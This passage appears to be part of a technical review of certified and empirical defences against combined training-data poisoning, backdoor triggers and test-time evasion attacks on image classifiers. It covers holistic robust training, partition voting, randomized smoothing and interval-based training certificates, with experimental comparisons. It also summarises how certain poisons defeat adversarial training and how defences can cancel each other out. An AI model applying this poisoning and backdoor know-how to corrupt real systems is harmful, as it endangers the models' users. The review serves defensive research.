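Choosing ρ is difficult because W(Q, P) depends on the unknown poison. An attacker who places the same number of points ten times as far away makes the part of the required radius due to poisoning ten times as large. Nietert and colleagues note that, in simple regression problems, such corruption can make the excess loss of standard Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large. The sampling distance s also shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. For Farokhi's wine data, with eleven measurements and a quality score per record, halving s takes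 about 4,000 times as many records.

Farokhi tested the method with linear regression on wine quality and house prices, and with logistic regression on census data. The attacks replaced inputs with random noise or changed the recorded outputs. Regularised models did better when enough of the data was poisoned, but on the wine data they did worse than ordinary regression when there was no attack. None of these crude attacks targeted the regulariser, so the results show that a penalty can limit the damage from crude corruption but provide little evidence about how well it works against a capable poisoner.

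### Why pessimism might help under random label flips

HR training helped when Bennouna and colleagues flipped training labels at random, even though a flipped label usually has a high loss and the HR loss should therefore give it extra weight. Pessimism in general cannot explain the benefit, because Zhai and colleagues found that flipped labels seriously harmed other forms of DRO.

The theory guarantees an upper bound on the model's loss once deployed, but it does not guarantee that HR training will beat ordinary training. The experiments show an improvement in particular settings, and any explanation for it is so far conjecture.

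A simple calculation suggests why the extra weight may do little harm. Suppose many photographs of ships are nearly identical, and a share η of them have the label "truck". Training on the usual classification loss, −log p, gives "ship" a probability of 1 − η. The HR loss moves a further share α of the weight to "truck", so the probability becomes 1 − η − α. With η = α = 0.1, the network's confidence in "ship" falls from 90% to 80%, but its answer remains "ship", as it does whenever η + α is below one half.

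CVaR can shift the weights much further. With η = 0.2 and g = 0.3, two-thirds of the examples it trains on would be mislabelled if the network favoured "ship". The CVaR loss is therefore lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 50%, which makes the prediction useless. Differences in how strongly methods reweight examples could therefore explain why flipped labels hurt one pessimistic method and not another.

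This would explain the absence of harm but not a benefit. A benefit could come from lower confidence, which may discourage the network from memorising wrong labels. It could also come from the perturbation set N, because a network that must make the same prediction throughout a neighbourhood cannot easily fit an isolated wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal cite evidence that AT resists memorising such labels. In that case the improvement would come from the protection against evasion, not from α. Tuning may also have contributed, since the researchers tried far more settings for HR training than for AT. Varying α on the same flipped labels, with N and r fixed, would help to separate these explanations.

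## What can be guaranteed against training-time and test-time attacks together

A certificate is a proved bound on how badly a model can do under a stated threat model. An average certificate bounds the model's expected loss over all future inputs, while a pointwise certificate proves that no permitted attack could change the model's answer to one particular input. The HR loss comes with an average certificate. Most other methods with guarantees against poisoning provide pointwise certificates.

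An average certificate limits how often the model fails but does not identify the inputs on which it fails. Suppose the expected value of the usual loss, −log p, is at most 0.3. Every error has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the model errs on at most 43% of inputs, which could be any inputs. A pointwise certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct, and it does not account for statistical error. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both labeled correctly and certified against the stated attack.

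Certified accuracy also gives a bound on average accuracy if the developers have clean test data that the attacker did not know. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 99% confidence that certified accuracy on all future inputs is at most 1.5 points below the measured figure. This bound is probably pessimistic for poisoning, because a pointwise certificate allows for a different worst-case training set for each test input, while a real poisoner has to choose one training set for all of them.

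### The holistic robust certificate

Let α′ be the real share of poisoned examples and N′ the set of perturbations the evasion attacker really uses. The developers choose larger limits α and N that leave a margin δ. This means that α is at least α′ + δ, and that N still contains every perturbation in N′ after a further move of up to δ. Bennouna and colleagues prove that, for any number of examples n,

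Pr[HR loss(θ) ≥ test loss(θ) for every θ] ≥ 1 − (4/δ)^m · e^(−rn)

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible examples. The words "for every θ" are essential. Training chooses θ using the same data, so a bound for one θ fixed in advance would not apply to the trained model.

The proof follows the data from the developers back to the source and then forward to deployment:

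1. The clean sample, before poisoning, differs from the developers' data in at most a share α′ of the examples.
2. About (4/δ)^m small balls are enough to cover all the distributions that a sample could resemble. If every distribution in a ball is further than r from D in KL divergence, the clean sample falls in that ball with probability at most e^(−rn). Adding up these probabilities shows that, except with probability (4/δ)^m · e^(−rn), the clean sample is within a transport margin δ of some distribution whose divergence from D is at most r.
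3. The evasion attacker turns D into D_test using perturbations in N′.
4. The transport steps add up. Poisoning and the margin together use at most α, and evasion and the margin together stay inside N. Since the order of sampling and evasion does not affect the worst-case loss, the HR loss is at least the loss on D_test.

Steps 1 to 3 concern only the data, so the result holds for every θ at once and does not depend on the number of weights. Bennouna and colleagues stress this advantage over several earlier certificates, because neural networks often have far more weights than training examples.

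The bound is also provably tight in a particular sense. If another formula gives a lower value than the HR loss for at least one model and one possible dataset, then there is a clean distribution, and an attacker within the limits, for which that formula fails as a bound with a probability that shrinks more slowly than e^(−rn). The proof constructs a distribution whose samples, after poisoning, occasionally match that dataset exactly. When they do, the other formula underestimates the test loss.

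This result is about the worst case and how quickly the failure probability falls as n grows. It does not imply that the HR loss is close to the test loss on ordinary data, or that the factor (4/δ)^m is as small as possible.

### How large the constant is

The theorem's main statement gives the probability as 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)). The O(1) term is m · log(4/δ), which does not grow with n but can be enormous.

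Suppose each input is d numbers between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change to any of them. A ball of radius 0.1 is then a cube with sides of 0.2, so five fit along each side of the space and m = 5^d. Labels only increase m. With r = 0.05 and n = 50,000, rn is 2,500. Since log(4/0.1) is about 3.69, the bound is informative only if m is at most 677.

| Dimensions d | m | m · log(4/δ) | Bound on the failure probability |
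| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 92 | e^(−2,408) |
| 4 | 625 | 2,306 | e^(−194) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 11,528 | above 1, so no guarantee |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, for which the theorem would need about 10^2149 training examples.

Real photographs occupy only a small part of this space, so m only has to be the number of balls needed to cover that part. But if m were 677, every possible photograph would have to differ from one of 677 reference images by at most 25 levels at every pixel. No set of 677 images could meet this condition for varied photographs of cats, ships and trucks.

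A margin of 0.1 would also require developers to set α at least 0.1 above the real share of poison and to choose an N that allows about 25 levels more than the real attack, whose usual limit is only 8. A smaller margin makes m grow even faster. A margin of 0.5 reduces m to 1, because a single ball covers the whole cube, but then α must be at least 0.5 and N must let every pixel move by half its range. The theorem would hold almost with certainty, but the HR loss would be too high to be useful.

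The HR loss may still exceed the test loss for images in practice, but this theorem's bound is too weak to guarantee it, and a sharper proof would be needed.

### Whether the premises hold

The theorem assumes that the clean examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test inputs before an attacker alters them. Photographs from the web often include near-duplicates, which are not independent, and a model may be used on a different population from the one that supplied its data. The margins α, N and r may not cover either problem.

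The guarantee also requires developers to know upper limits on the corruption. The theorem covers every choice of θ but not every choice of α and N, so selecting these limits by validation can lose the guarantee. Both limits must be strictly larger than the real corruption, and r must be above zero. In their combined experiments, Bennouna and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and used evasion attacks of size 0.1. Only three of the 64 parameter settings they tried meet these conditions. If validation selects one of the other 61 because it gives a lower error, the theorem does not apply.

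Projected gradient descent (PGD) introduces another gap because it can underestimate both the test loss and the HR loss. Suppose the worst perturbations give an average loss of 2.0 on test images, but PGD finds only perturbations that give 1.2. The estimated HR loss, which is also too low, might be 1.4. The experiment would appear to confirm the bound because 1.4 exceeds 1.2, although the real test loss of 2.0 is higher than both estimates.

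Replacing PGD with a method that gives proven upper bounds, such as interval bound propagation, would close this gap if the developers also had an upper bound on M, the worst possible loss. The HR loss never falls when its component losses rise, so overestimating them keeps the guarantee valid but makes the training objective more pessimistic.

Bennouna and colleagues respond to doubts about the theory with experiments. Under combined sampling error, label flips and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the training loss was usually above the test loss for HR but not for the competing methods. In separate tests without evasion, the HR training loss exceeded the test loss whenever α was roughly equal to or greater than the share of flipped labels. These tests are cleaner evidence because they don't involve PGD, but the label flips were random, so the bound could still fail against a capable attacker.

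### Voting among models that share no data

Pointwise methods avoid the covering number m because they do not describe the whole distribution. One such method, deep partition aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020), limits how many models a poisoned example can affect. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes DPA as a deterministic version of bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data. DPA uses a hash function, a fixed rule, to assign each example to one of k subsets. It then trains one model on each subset, and the k models vote on each input.

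Adding or removing an example affects one subset and therefore at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If 38 of 50 models vote "ship" and nine vote "truck", the lead is 29, so an attacker would have to change 15 votes to reverse the result. The result is therefore guaranteed to stay the same after any 14 additions or removals, or after any seven replacements, since each replacement can affect two subsets.

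This certificate holds with certainty whatever the poison contains, including large stickers and wrong labels. But it needs many models. Withstanding 500 poisoned examples added to CIFAR-10 takes more than 1,000 models, even if their vote is unanimous, which leaves only about 50 examples to train each one. Collecting more data would not help if the share of poison stayed the same. Bennouna and colleagues used at most 50 subsets in their comparison because they trained on reduced datasets and the subsets were already small.

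DPA alone offers no protection against evasion. Bennouna and colleagues also trained each of its models with PGD, but the combination has no joint certificate because this kind of adversarial training (AT) gives no guarantee for any particular input. A joint certificate would be possible if the individual models had certificates against evasion. Suppose that 30 of the 50 models vote "ship" and provably keep that answer under evasion. In the worst case, the attacker switches the other 20 votes to "truck", which leaves "ship" with a lead of ten. "Ship" would then still win if four training examples were also added or removed.

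Partitioning can also limit sparse attacks, which change only a few features of an input but may change them by any amount. Rose and Oprea classify Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2024 certificate for a union of sparse attacks as a deterministic partitioning method. Dividing the pixels instead of the images shows why partitioning suits such a union. If each model sees only its own set of pixel positions, an attacker who alters five positions can affect at most five models, whether the changes are in training images, test images or both. Every model still sees the labels, so this argument does not cover wrong labels.

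### Adding noise to the training data

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, can also cover poisoning if developers treat the whole training set as part of the input. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that this is possible in theory but concludes that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors. According to Lorenz and colleagues, its experiment used 100 black-and-white digits from two MNIST classes. The certificate covered changes to two pixels across all the training images and the test image.

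Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed this approach further. They add independent Gaussian noise to every training image, train a model on the result, and repeat this with fresh noise up to 1,000 times. The models then vote. If the leading class receives a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the answer cannot change as long as

√(Σ |δᵢ|²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where δᵢ is the change the attacker made to training image i. The right-hand side is the usual certified radius from randomised smoothing, but the attacker's changes to all the training images count against it together. For shares of 90% and 10% and σ = 0.2, it is 0.256. The attacker can therefore add a trigger of length 0.1 to six images without affecting the answer. If the attacker poisons 500 images, the certificate covers only triggers of length 0.011.

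The certificate compares two smoothed models on the same triggered image, one trained with the trigger patterns and one trained without them. The training labels are the same for both models, so the certificate does not cover label flipping. Weber and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius. For any attack beyond that radius, some training procedure would give the same votes on unaltered data but a different answer after the attack. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires information about how the particular model learns.

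In the experiments, each network started from pretrained weights and trained on 0.1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is 60 or 50 images. Triggers had a length of 0.1, far less than a conspicuous sticker. On triggered test images that had fooled an ordinary network, certified accuracy was about 24% for both datasets. It was between 9% and 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the experiments used 200 models and 1% of the data. Actual accuracy on the attacked images was higher, about 43% on CIFAR-10, so much of the measured protection was unproven. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about three points, from roughly 60% to 57%.

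Adding a fixed random offset to the test images, specific to each model, was important in reaching these figures. The networks had trained on noisy images, so they did badly on clean ones. Adding ordinary random noise at test time would have weakened the certificate. Weber and colleagues instead computed the noise from a hash of the trained weights, which makes it part of the model. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

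### Combining sampling with noise

Rose and Oprea combine random subsampling with noise on the features, labels and test input. Sampling keeps most of the poison out of any given model's training data, and noise limits the influence of the rest. Earlier methods used only one of these protections. Pure bagging assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker control of the model, while Weber and colleagues' method trains every model on all the poison.

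A simplified calculation shows the benefit. Suppose 1% of the training set is poisoned and each model trains on k = 100 examples, drawn at random with replacement. The number s of poisoned examples in a sample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1. With Gaussian noise of size σ, and changes of length at most ε to each poisoned example, any class's share of the vote can change by at most

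τ = Σₛ Pr(s) · [2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1]

The term in brackets is the total variation distance between the noisy training samples with and without the attacker's changes. When ε = σ, τ is about 0.29, so the answer is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than 58 percentage points, for example with 80% of the vote to 20%.

With pure bagging, τ is the probability that a sample contains any poison, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. This is too high to certify even a unanimous vote. Bagging could certify one only with at most 68 examples per model, which is close to the limit for DPA.

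A trigger on the test image removes much of this gain. It changes ε√s in the formula to √(ε²s + ε_te²), where ε_te limits the length of the trigger, so the attacker has some influence even when a sample contains no poison. If ε_te = ε, τ rises to about 0.50, and this simple bound no longer certifies any answer. The full framework uses sharper measures called hockey-stick divergences, which can still give certificates in such cases. It also reproduces the certificates of an earlier method, BagFlip, which handles only discrete features and assumes a limit on how many of them an attacker changes.

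In tests of clean-label backdoors on two-digit MNIST, with training changes and triggers of length up to 1, certified accuracy was over 45% when 2% of the data was poisoned. The method of Weber and colleagues certified almost nothing when more than 0.5% was poisoned. On full MNIST, limiting each change to length 1 improved the certificate considerably, but a limit of 2, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, gave almost the same certificate as no limit. Adding noise to the labels improved on pure bagging only in tasks with two classes.

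These certificates are probabilistic because the vote shares come from a finite number of models. They also require a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They describe an alternative by Saxena and colleagues (2026) that draws on differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single training example has much influence on the result. Their method can analyse a training procedure that adds noise at every step.

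### Following every possible training run

Lorenz and colleagues take a different approach. Their method, FullCert, trains one model while keeping track of every value its weights could have taken under the permitted attacks:

1. Replace each pixel of every training image with an interval containing all the values the attacker could give it.
2. Calculate intervals for the network's outputs, losses and gradients.
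3. Use the gradient intervals to update the weights, which become intervals themselves.
4. After training, pass an interval around each test image through the network. If the correct class wins for every combination of values, the answer has a certificate.

The certificate covers simultaneous changes to all training images and to the test image, even when one adversary coordinates them. It holds with certainty in exact arithmetic, but the software does not account for rounding errors.

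The main problem is that the intervals grow too quickly. Suppose a model has one weight θ, which starts at 0 and moves towards a data point z by the rule θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − z). If the attacker can place z anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the possible values of θ after 50 steps all lie within 0.1 of their midpoint. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ on the right-hand side as if they varied independently, so it adds their uncertainties at every step. After 50 steps, its interval extends 11.6 on either side of the midpoint. This bound is valid but more than 100 times too wide.

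Lorenz and colleagues therefore recommend few training steps and small step sizes. They tested very small perturbations, up to 0.001 on a two-dimensional toy dataset and 0.0001 on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a pixel in a standard 8-bit image is 1/255, about 39 times the MNIST limit. Training from scratch gave certified accuracy of 75% on the toy data and 60% on the digits. Starting from a model trained on 100 trusted examples gave better results, but developers need to have those examples.

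Later methods are designed to give tighter bounds on training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes certificates for a given model and training algorithm, so developers can assess existing defences as well as new ones. Its certificates are sound, meaning they are never wrong, but may be incomplete, meaning the method may fail to certify a safe answer. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* provides sound and complete certification for standard, unmodified training by turning the search for the worst attack into an exact optimisation problem. Exact certification is hard to scale because, as Lorenz and colleagues point out, certifying even one answer of a network with fixed weights is NP-complete, and training involves many passes through the network.

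### The certificates side by side

| Method | What it certifies | Attacker | Models trained | Scale or result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HR loss | Average loss | Replaces a share α of the training data and perturbs test inputs within N | 1 | No guarantee at the size of CIFAR-10 images |
| DPA | One answer | Adds or removes a limited number of training examples | One per subset | About 50 examples per model to withstand 1% poison |
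| Weber and colleagues | One answer | Adds triggers of limited total length to training images | 200 to 1,000 | About 24% of successfully attacked CIFAR-10 images |
| Rose and Oprea | One answer | Changes a limited number of training examples and the test input, each by a limited amount | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 45% on two-digit MNIST with 2% poison |
| Lorenz and colleagues | One answer | Changes every training and test pixel by up to 0.0001 | 1 | 60% on two-digit MNIST |

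The percentages are not directly comparable, because the attackers differ so much. Results for two classes also need a baseline. A classifier that always predicts "1" is correct about half the time, and no attack can change its prediction because it ignores both its training data and its input. This useless classifier therefore has a certified accuracy above 45% against any attacker who leaves the true class unchanged, and a result of 60% is only slightly better.

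Certifying robustness is difficult even without poisoning. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2026), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, assume clean training data and certify networks against several kinds of test-time perturbation at once. Their certified accuracy against the union of these perturbations was 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

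## What experiments on combined threats have measured

Few experiments train a model on poisoned data and then attack its inputs. Bennouna and colleagues tested the holistic robust (HR) loss most directly, in a comparison on CIFAR-10 that combined both kinds of corruption with a shortage of training data. Other studies test different methods or measure how one defence affects another.

### Eight methods under five conditions

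The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with each of eight methods. To create statistical error, they kept a random quarter of the training set, or 12,500 images. For poisoning, they gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. For evasion, they attacked the test images with ten-step PGD, limiting the ℓ2 norm of the change across the whole image to 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They ran ten trials of each condition, with new random samples and label flips, and chose each method's parameters on a validation set.

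The average test errors were:

| Method | No corruption | Evasion | Small sample and poisoning | Small sample and evasion | All three | All three, worst trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HR | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% | 38.9% |
| PGD | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| PGD plus DPA | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| DPA | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
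| TRADES | 13.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 43.3% | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| KL-DRO | 9.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 43.9% | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| Total-variation DRO | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| ERM | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% | 55.5% |

With evasion, poisoning and sampling error all present, HR training had an error rate 4.0 points lower than PGD, the next best method. HR's worst trial was better than PGD's average, so luck in the sampling is unlikely to explain the difference.

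The shortage of data increased error the most. Under evasion, cutting the training set to a quarter raised PGD's error from 20.2% to 33.8%, and flipping labels then added 6.8 points. For HR, the smaller training set added 14.5 points and the flipped labels added 3.6. HR training therefore roughly halved the harm from wrong labels but did not visibly reduce the harm from a small sample, although one of its three parameters is meant to do so.

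### Where the holistic loss gained

HR training tied with KL-DRO on uncorrupted data and with total-variation DRO under poisoning, where even the worst trials match at 27.1%, although Bennouna and colleagues write that it beats every other method in every setting. Both ties probably arose because validation reduced HR training to the simpler method. Total-variation DRO, for example, is a special case of HR training, and the researchers searched the same values of α for both, so the two rows describe the same procedure if validation set the two unneeded parameters to zero. KL-DRO, total-variation DRO and ERM probably also became the same procedure in the column for small samples and evasion, where all three have an average of 43.9% and a worst trial of 50.5%.

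The 64 HR settings include every setting of PGD, KL-DRO and total-variation DRO, as well as ERM. With good validation, HR training should therefore match the best of these methods even if combining protections brings no benefit. This helps a developer who doesn't know which corruption to expect. But only the columns where HR training clearly beats all its special cases are evidence that combining protections helps. The best evidence is the 4.0-point gain under all three sources. The 0.8-point gain with a small sample and evasion is much weaker evidence, because HR's worst trial there (34.4%) was worse than PGD's average.

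Small gaps in this table may also be unreliable because validation did not always select the best settings. PGD's search included a perturbation size of zero, which is ordinary training, yet PGD did worse than ERM on uncorrupted data (10.6% against 9.4%). KL-DRO and total-variation DRO could also have been set to match ERM, but they did 2.7 and 5.4 points worse than ERM under evasion.

The results help explain why HR training resists flipped labels. Total-variation DRO perturbs no images but still cut the error under poisoning from 28.8% to 25.3%, while PGD increased it to 30.1%, so training on perturbed images cannot be the main reason. In a separate experiment, Bennouna and colleagues varied only α, with up to 25% of the labels flipped. A positive α lowered the test loss, and by more when more labels were wrong, until α became too large and made the model overcautious.

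Another experiment varied only r, using between 5% and 50% of the training data. A positive r lowered the average test loss and its variation between trials, mostly when data were scarce. But a network can lower its loss by becoming less confident, without changing any of its answers, and the gain in accuracy seems to be much smaller. With a small sample and flipped labels, KL-DRO was only 0.4 points more accurate than ERM.

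### Why two defences did worse than one

Combining PGD with deep partition aggregation (DPA), which splits the data among separate models that vote, gave an error of 45.2% under evasion, poisoning and sampling error together, compared with 40.6% for PGD alone. Bennouna and colleagues suggest that the two defences interact badly.

Without poisoning, adding DPA to PGD raised the error on small samples from 33.8% to 47.1%. Flipping labels then raised PGD's error by 6.8 points to 40.6%, while the combination's fell by 1.9 points to 45.2%. The combination still had the higher error, but the gap had narrowed from 13.3 points to 4.6.

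Splitting the small dataset had the expected drawback of leaving each model with little training data. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 50 subsets, so each model had at most 2,500 images, and at most 250 with 50 subsets. This shortage especially harms adversarial training (AT), which needs more data than ordinary training. Validation could not avoid the problem, because the search did not include training on the undivided dataset.

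The test was also poorly suited to DPA. Random flips across the dataset reach every subset, so each model trains on about 10% wrong labels. With five models, DPA can guarantee an answer against at most two added examples, but the test changed 1,250 labels. A fairer test of DPA would use a few very damaging examples and the full dataset. The result therefore shows that combining defences can backfire when data are scarce, but not that PGD and DPA are a bad combination in general.

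### Robust overfitting with the holistic loss

Bennouna and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Rice and colleagues had discovered robust overfitting. This time they used all of CIFAR-10, no poison, and the usual ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8 per pixel. HR training used a positive r and α = 0. The errors under attack were:

| Method | Best during training | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
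| AT | 46.8% | 53.9% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| HR | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| AT with early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |

The HR loss greatly reduced the rise in error late in training, but stopping adversarial training early did 2.7 points better than HR training. The best HR result was also a point worse than the best result from adversarial training. The early-stopping figures are identical to those Rice and colleagues published, so they probably did not come from the new run, and small differences between them and the other rows may not mean much.

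The researchers argue that HR training removes the need for early stopping because its test loss keeps falling, but its test error still rose. They add that AT's error changes steeply around its minimum, which could make early stopping unreliable on small datasets. This is plausible, although early stopping worked well for Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

Bennouna and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstract, but this is fair only relative to the methods they compared. Their error of 49.6% corresponds to an accuracy of 50.4%, while adversarial weight perturbation had already reached 60.0% accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack, although with a larger network and extra training data.

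### How demanding the test was

The evasion attack in the combined comparison was very small. Its perturbation had length 0.1, which, if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by less than half a level out of 255. The usual attack can change every number by 8 levels and reach a length of 1.74, about 17 times as much. The small attack still raised the error of ordinary training from 9.4% to 35.4%.

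Bennouna and colleagues acknowledge that Rice and colleagues used a larger attack, and write that "such an adversary causes catastrophic overfitting" when poisoning and a small sample are also present. "Such an adversary" most likely means the larger attack, though it could also mean the one they used. Either way, these results don't show whether HR training keeps its advantage at the usual perturbation sizes. The need to shrink the attack suggests that none of the methods they tried could achieve joint robustness at those sizes.

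Ten-step PGD also overestimates accuracy under attack. The step size was 0.2, twice the permitted perturbation length, so every step overshot and the attack could only try points on the edge of the permitted set. This may cause little error, because the loss is probably close to linear for such small perturbations and the worst point is then on the edge anyway, but it would matter more for larger perturbations. The comparison did not include AutoAttack or any attack designed specifically against HR-trained networks.

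The test's main weakness is that it flips labels at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the poison and could coordinate it with the later perturbations. The poison that Wang and colleagues designed to defeat adversarial training cut accuracy under PGD on SVHN from 56.9% to 0.5%. It altered every training image, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but a defence that halves a loss of 6.8 points from random errors may do nothing against such an attack.

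The choice of parameters raises a further question. Bennouna and colleagues set aside 30% of the training data for validation but do not specify whether those labels were clean. If they flipped labels before splitting the data, the validation set contained wrong labels too. With random flips this does little harm. Suppose a model's true error is e. A correct answer counts as wrong 10% of the time, and a wrong answer counts as right when the flipped label happens to match it, which is 10% × 1/9 of the time. The measured error is then

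0.1 · (1 − e) + e · (1 − 0.1/9) ≈ 0.1 + 0.89e

The measured error always rises with the true error e, so the best model still looks best on average. True errors of 36.6% and 40.6% would be measured as 42.5% and 46.1%. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could change this ranking, for example by mislabelling exactly those validation images that a robust model gets right. HR training uses validation to find three parameters, so poisoning the validation set is an obvious attack, and random flips do not test for it.

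The baselines could have been stronger. The researchers tried only 12 settings of PGD plus DPA, compared with 64 of HR training. They trained for 300 epochs without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and did not include early-stopped AT, which beat HR training in the other experiment. Their ordinary network misclassified 9.4% of clean images, compared with 4.8% for the one Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. Part of HR's 4.0-point advantage might therefore disappear against a well-tuned baseline.

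### Poisoning that succeeds once overfitting begins

*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) connects all three sources more closely. It describes a targeted poisoning attack on networks trained with adversarial training (AT) at ε = 2. The attack rarely succeeded if training ended before robust overfitting began, but it could easily control the network's behaviour if training continued past that point. The poisoned images also worked against two faster variants of AT, although the attacker had prepared them using the standard version.

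This makes sense if the network has to memorise the poisoned examples before they can affect its answers. It also means that the length of training can determine whether a defence appears to work. Early stopping may protect against some poisoning as well as overfitting, and other methods that reduce overfitting, such as the HR loss, might do the same. The HR experiments don't test this, because random flips don't target particular answers.

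Outside image classification, *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024) tests a joint defence for software that manages distributed energy resources. Its main advantage over the CIFAR-10 comparison is that it varies the strength of both attacks. The poisoning affects 10% of a dataset at one of three strengths, and the evasion attack also has three strengths. The average accuracy over ten runs was:

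| Poisoning strength | Method | Evasion 40% | Evasion 70% | Evasion 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Joint defence | 82.8% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| 40% | Baseline | 81.5% | 91.8% | 93.7% |
| 70% | Joint defence | 82.6% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 70% | Baseline | 75.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| 100% | Joint defence | 83.6% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| 100% | Baseline | 71.1% | 76.9% | 83.5% |

Accuracy was higher under stronger evasion, presumably because the classifier's task is to detect attacks and larger ones are easier to detect. Poisoning hardly affected the joint defence's accuracy at any level of evasion, while the baseline's accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points as the poisoning grew stronger. The measured benefit of the joint defence therefore depended on the level of poisoning tested. It was very large at the highest level but unclear under weak poisoning, where the two methods were within a standard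 deviation of each other.

### Defences that undo each other

Developers who cannot train with a joint objective may try to combine existing defences, such as PGD and DPA. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences affect risks they were not designed for. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain most of these side effects, and they list factors that influence both, such as model size and the number of rare examples in the data. They predict a side effect from the factors that a defence and a risk share. The defence should increase the risk if its effectiveness and the risk both rise or both fall as a shared factor increases, and reduce the risk if one rises while the other falls.

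For AT and poisoning, the rule is inconclusive. AT needs a large model, and large models memorise poison more easily, so AT should increase the risk. But having many rare examples in the data makes AT less effective and poisoning more effective, which under the rule implies that AT should reduce the risk. Duddu and colleagues leave such conflicts to expert judgement. The inconclusive result is consistent with the experiments, in which AT blocked some kinds of poison and strengthened others, but it means the framework cannot replace a test.

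The survey also identifies a danger in differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and so looks like a natural defence against poisoning. Private training tends to leave training examples closer to the decision boundary, which makes evasion easier. It can also make the gradients uninformative. PGD then fails to find damaging perturbations that an attack without gradients would find, and the network looks more robust than it is. (The survey cites one study in which a suitable choice of settings did make private training robust to evasion.)

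Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested pairs of defences in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. One pair was TRADES, to resist evasion, followed by pruning, which removes parts of the trained network that seem to carry a backdoor. The attacker put a white 5-by-5 patch on 10% of the training images. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and UTKFace, where the network had to recognise whether a person was under 30.

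| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 91.0% | 8.0% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 86.9% | 76.6% | not given |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pruning | 86.5% | not given | 66.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both | 90.4% | 46.0% | 79.7% |
| UTKFace | None | 80.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| UTKFace | TRADES | 73.4% | 37.4% | not given |
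| UTKFace | Pruning | 65.4% | not given | 8.6% |
| UTKFace | Both | 80.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On UTKFace, combining adversarial training with pruning removed the backdoor completely, but also removed all robustness to evasion. On Fashion-MNIST, the combination lost 30 points of robustness and still left the backdoor mostly working. Trying other strengths of TRADES and other pruning thresholds did not solve the problem. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters store both the backdoor and what the network learned from adversarial examples, so pruning removes both. Clean accuracy returned to about the level of an undefended network, which supports the idea that pruning undid the adversarial training.

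These evasion figures are more trustworthy than those in the HR comparison because the researchers used several versions of AutoAttack, tuned them for each combination and reported results for the most damaging one. But the pruning results on Fashion-MNIST varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for pruning alone, so the rise in backdoor success from 66.4% to 79.7% may be due to chance.

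The study mainly aimed to find a rule that predicts conflicts without expensive experiments. Under this rule, defences at different stages conflict only if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, some owners mark their models with a harmless backdoor, which backdoor removal erases. The rule was right for 27 of 30 new combinations, and TRADES with pruning was one of the three failures. The rule predicted that these two would work together because TRADES does not rely on any weakness that pruning removes. Duddu and colleagues did not test pairs of defences that both operate during training, the category closest to the HR loss.

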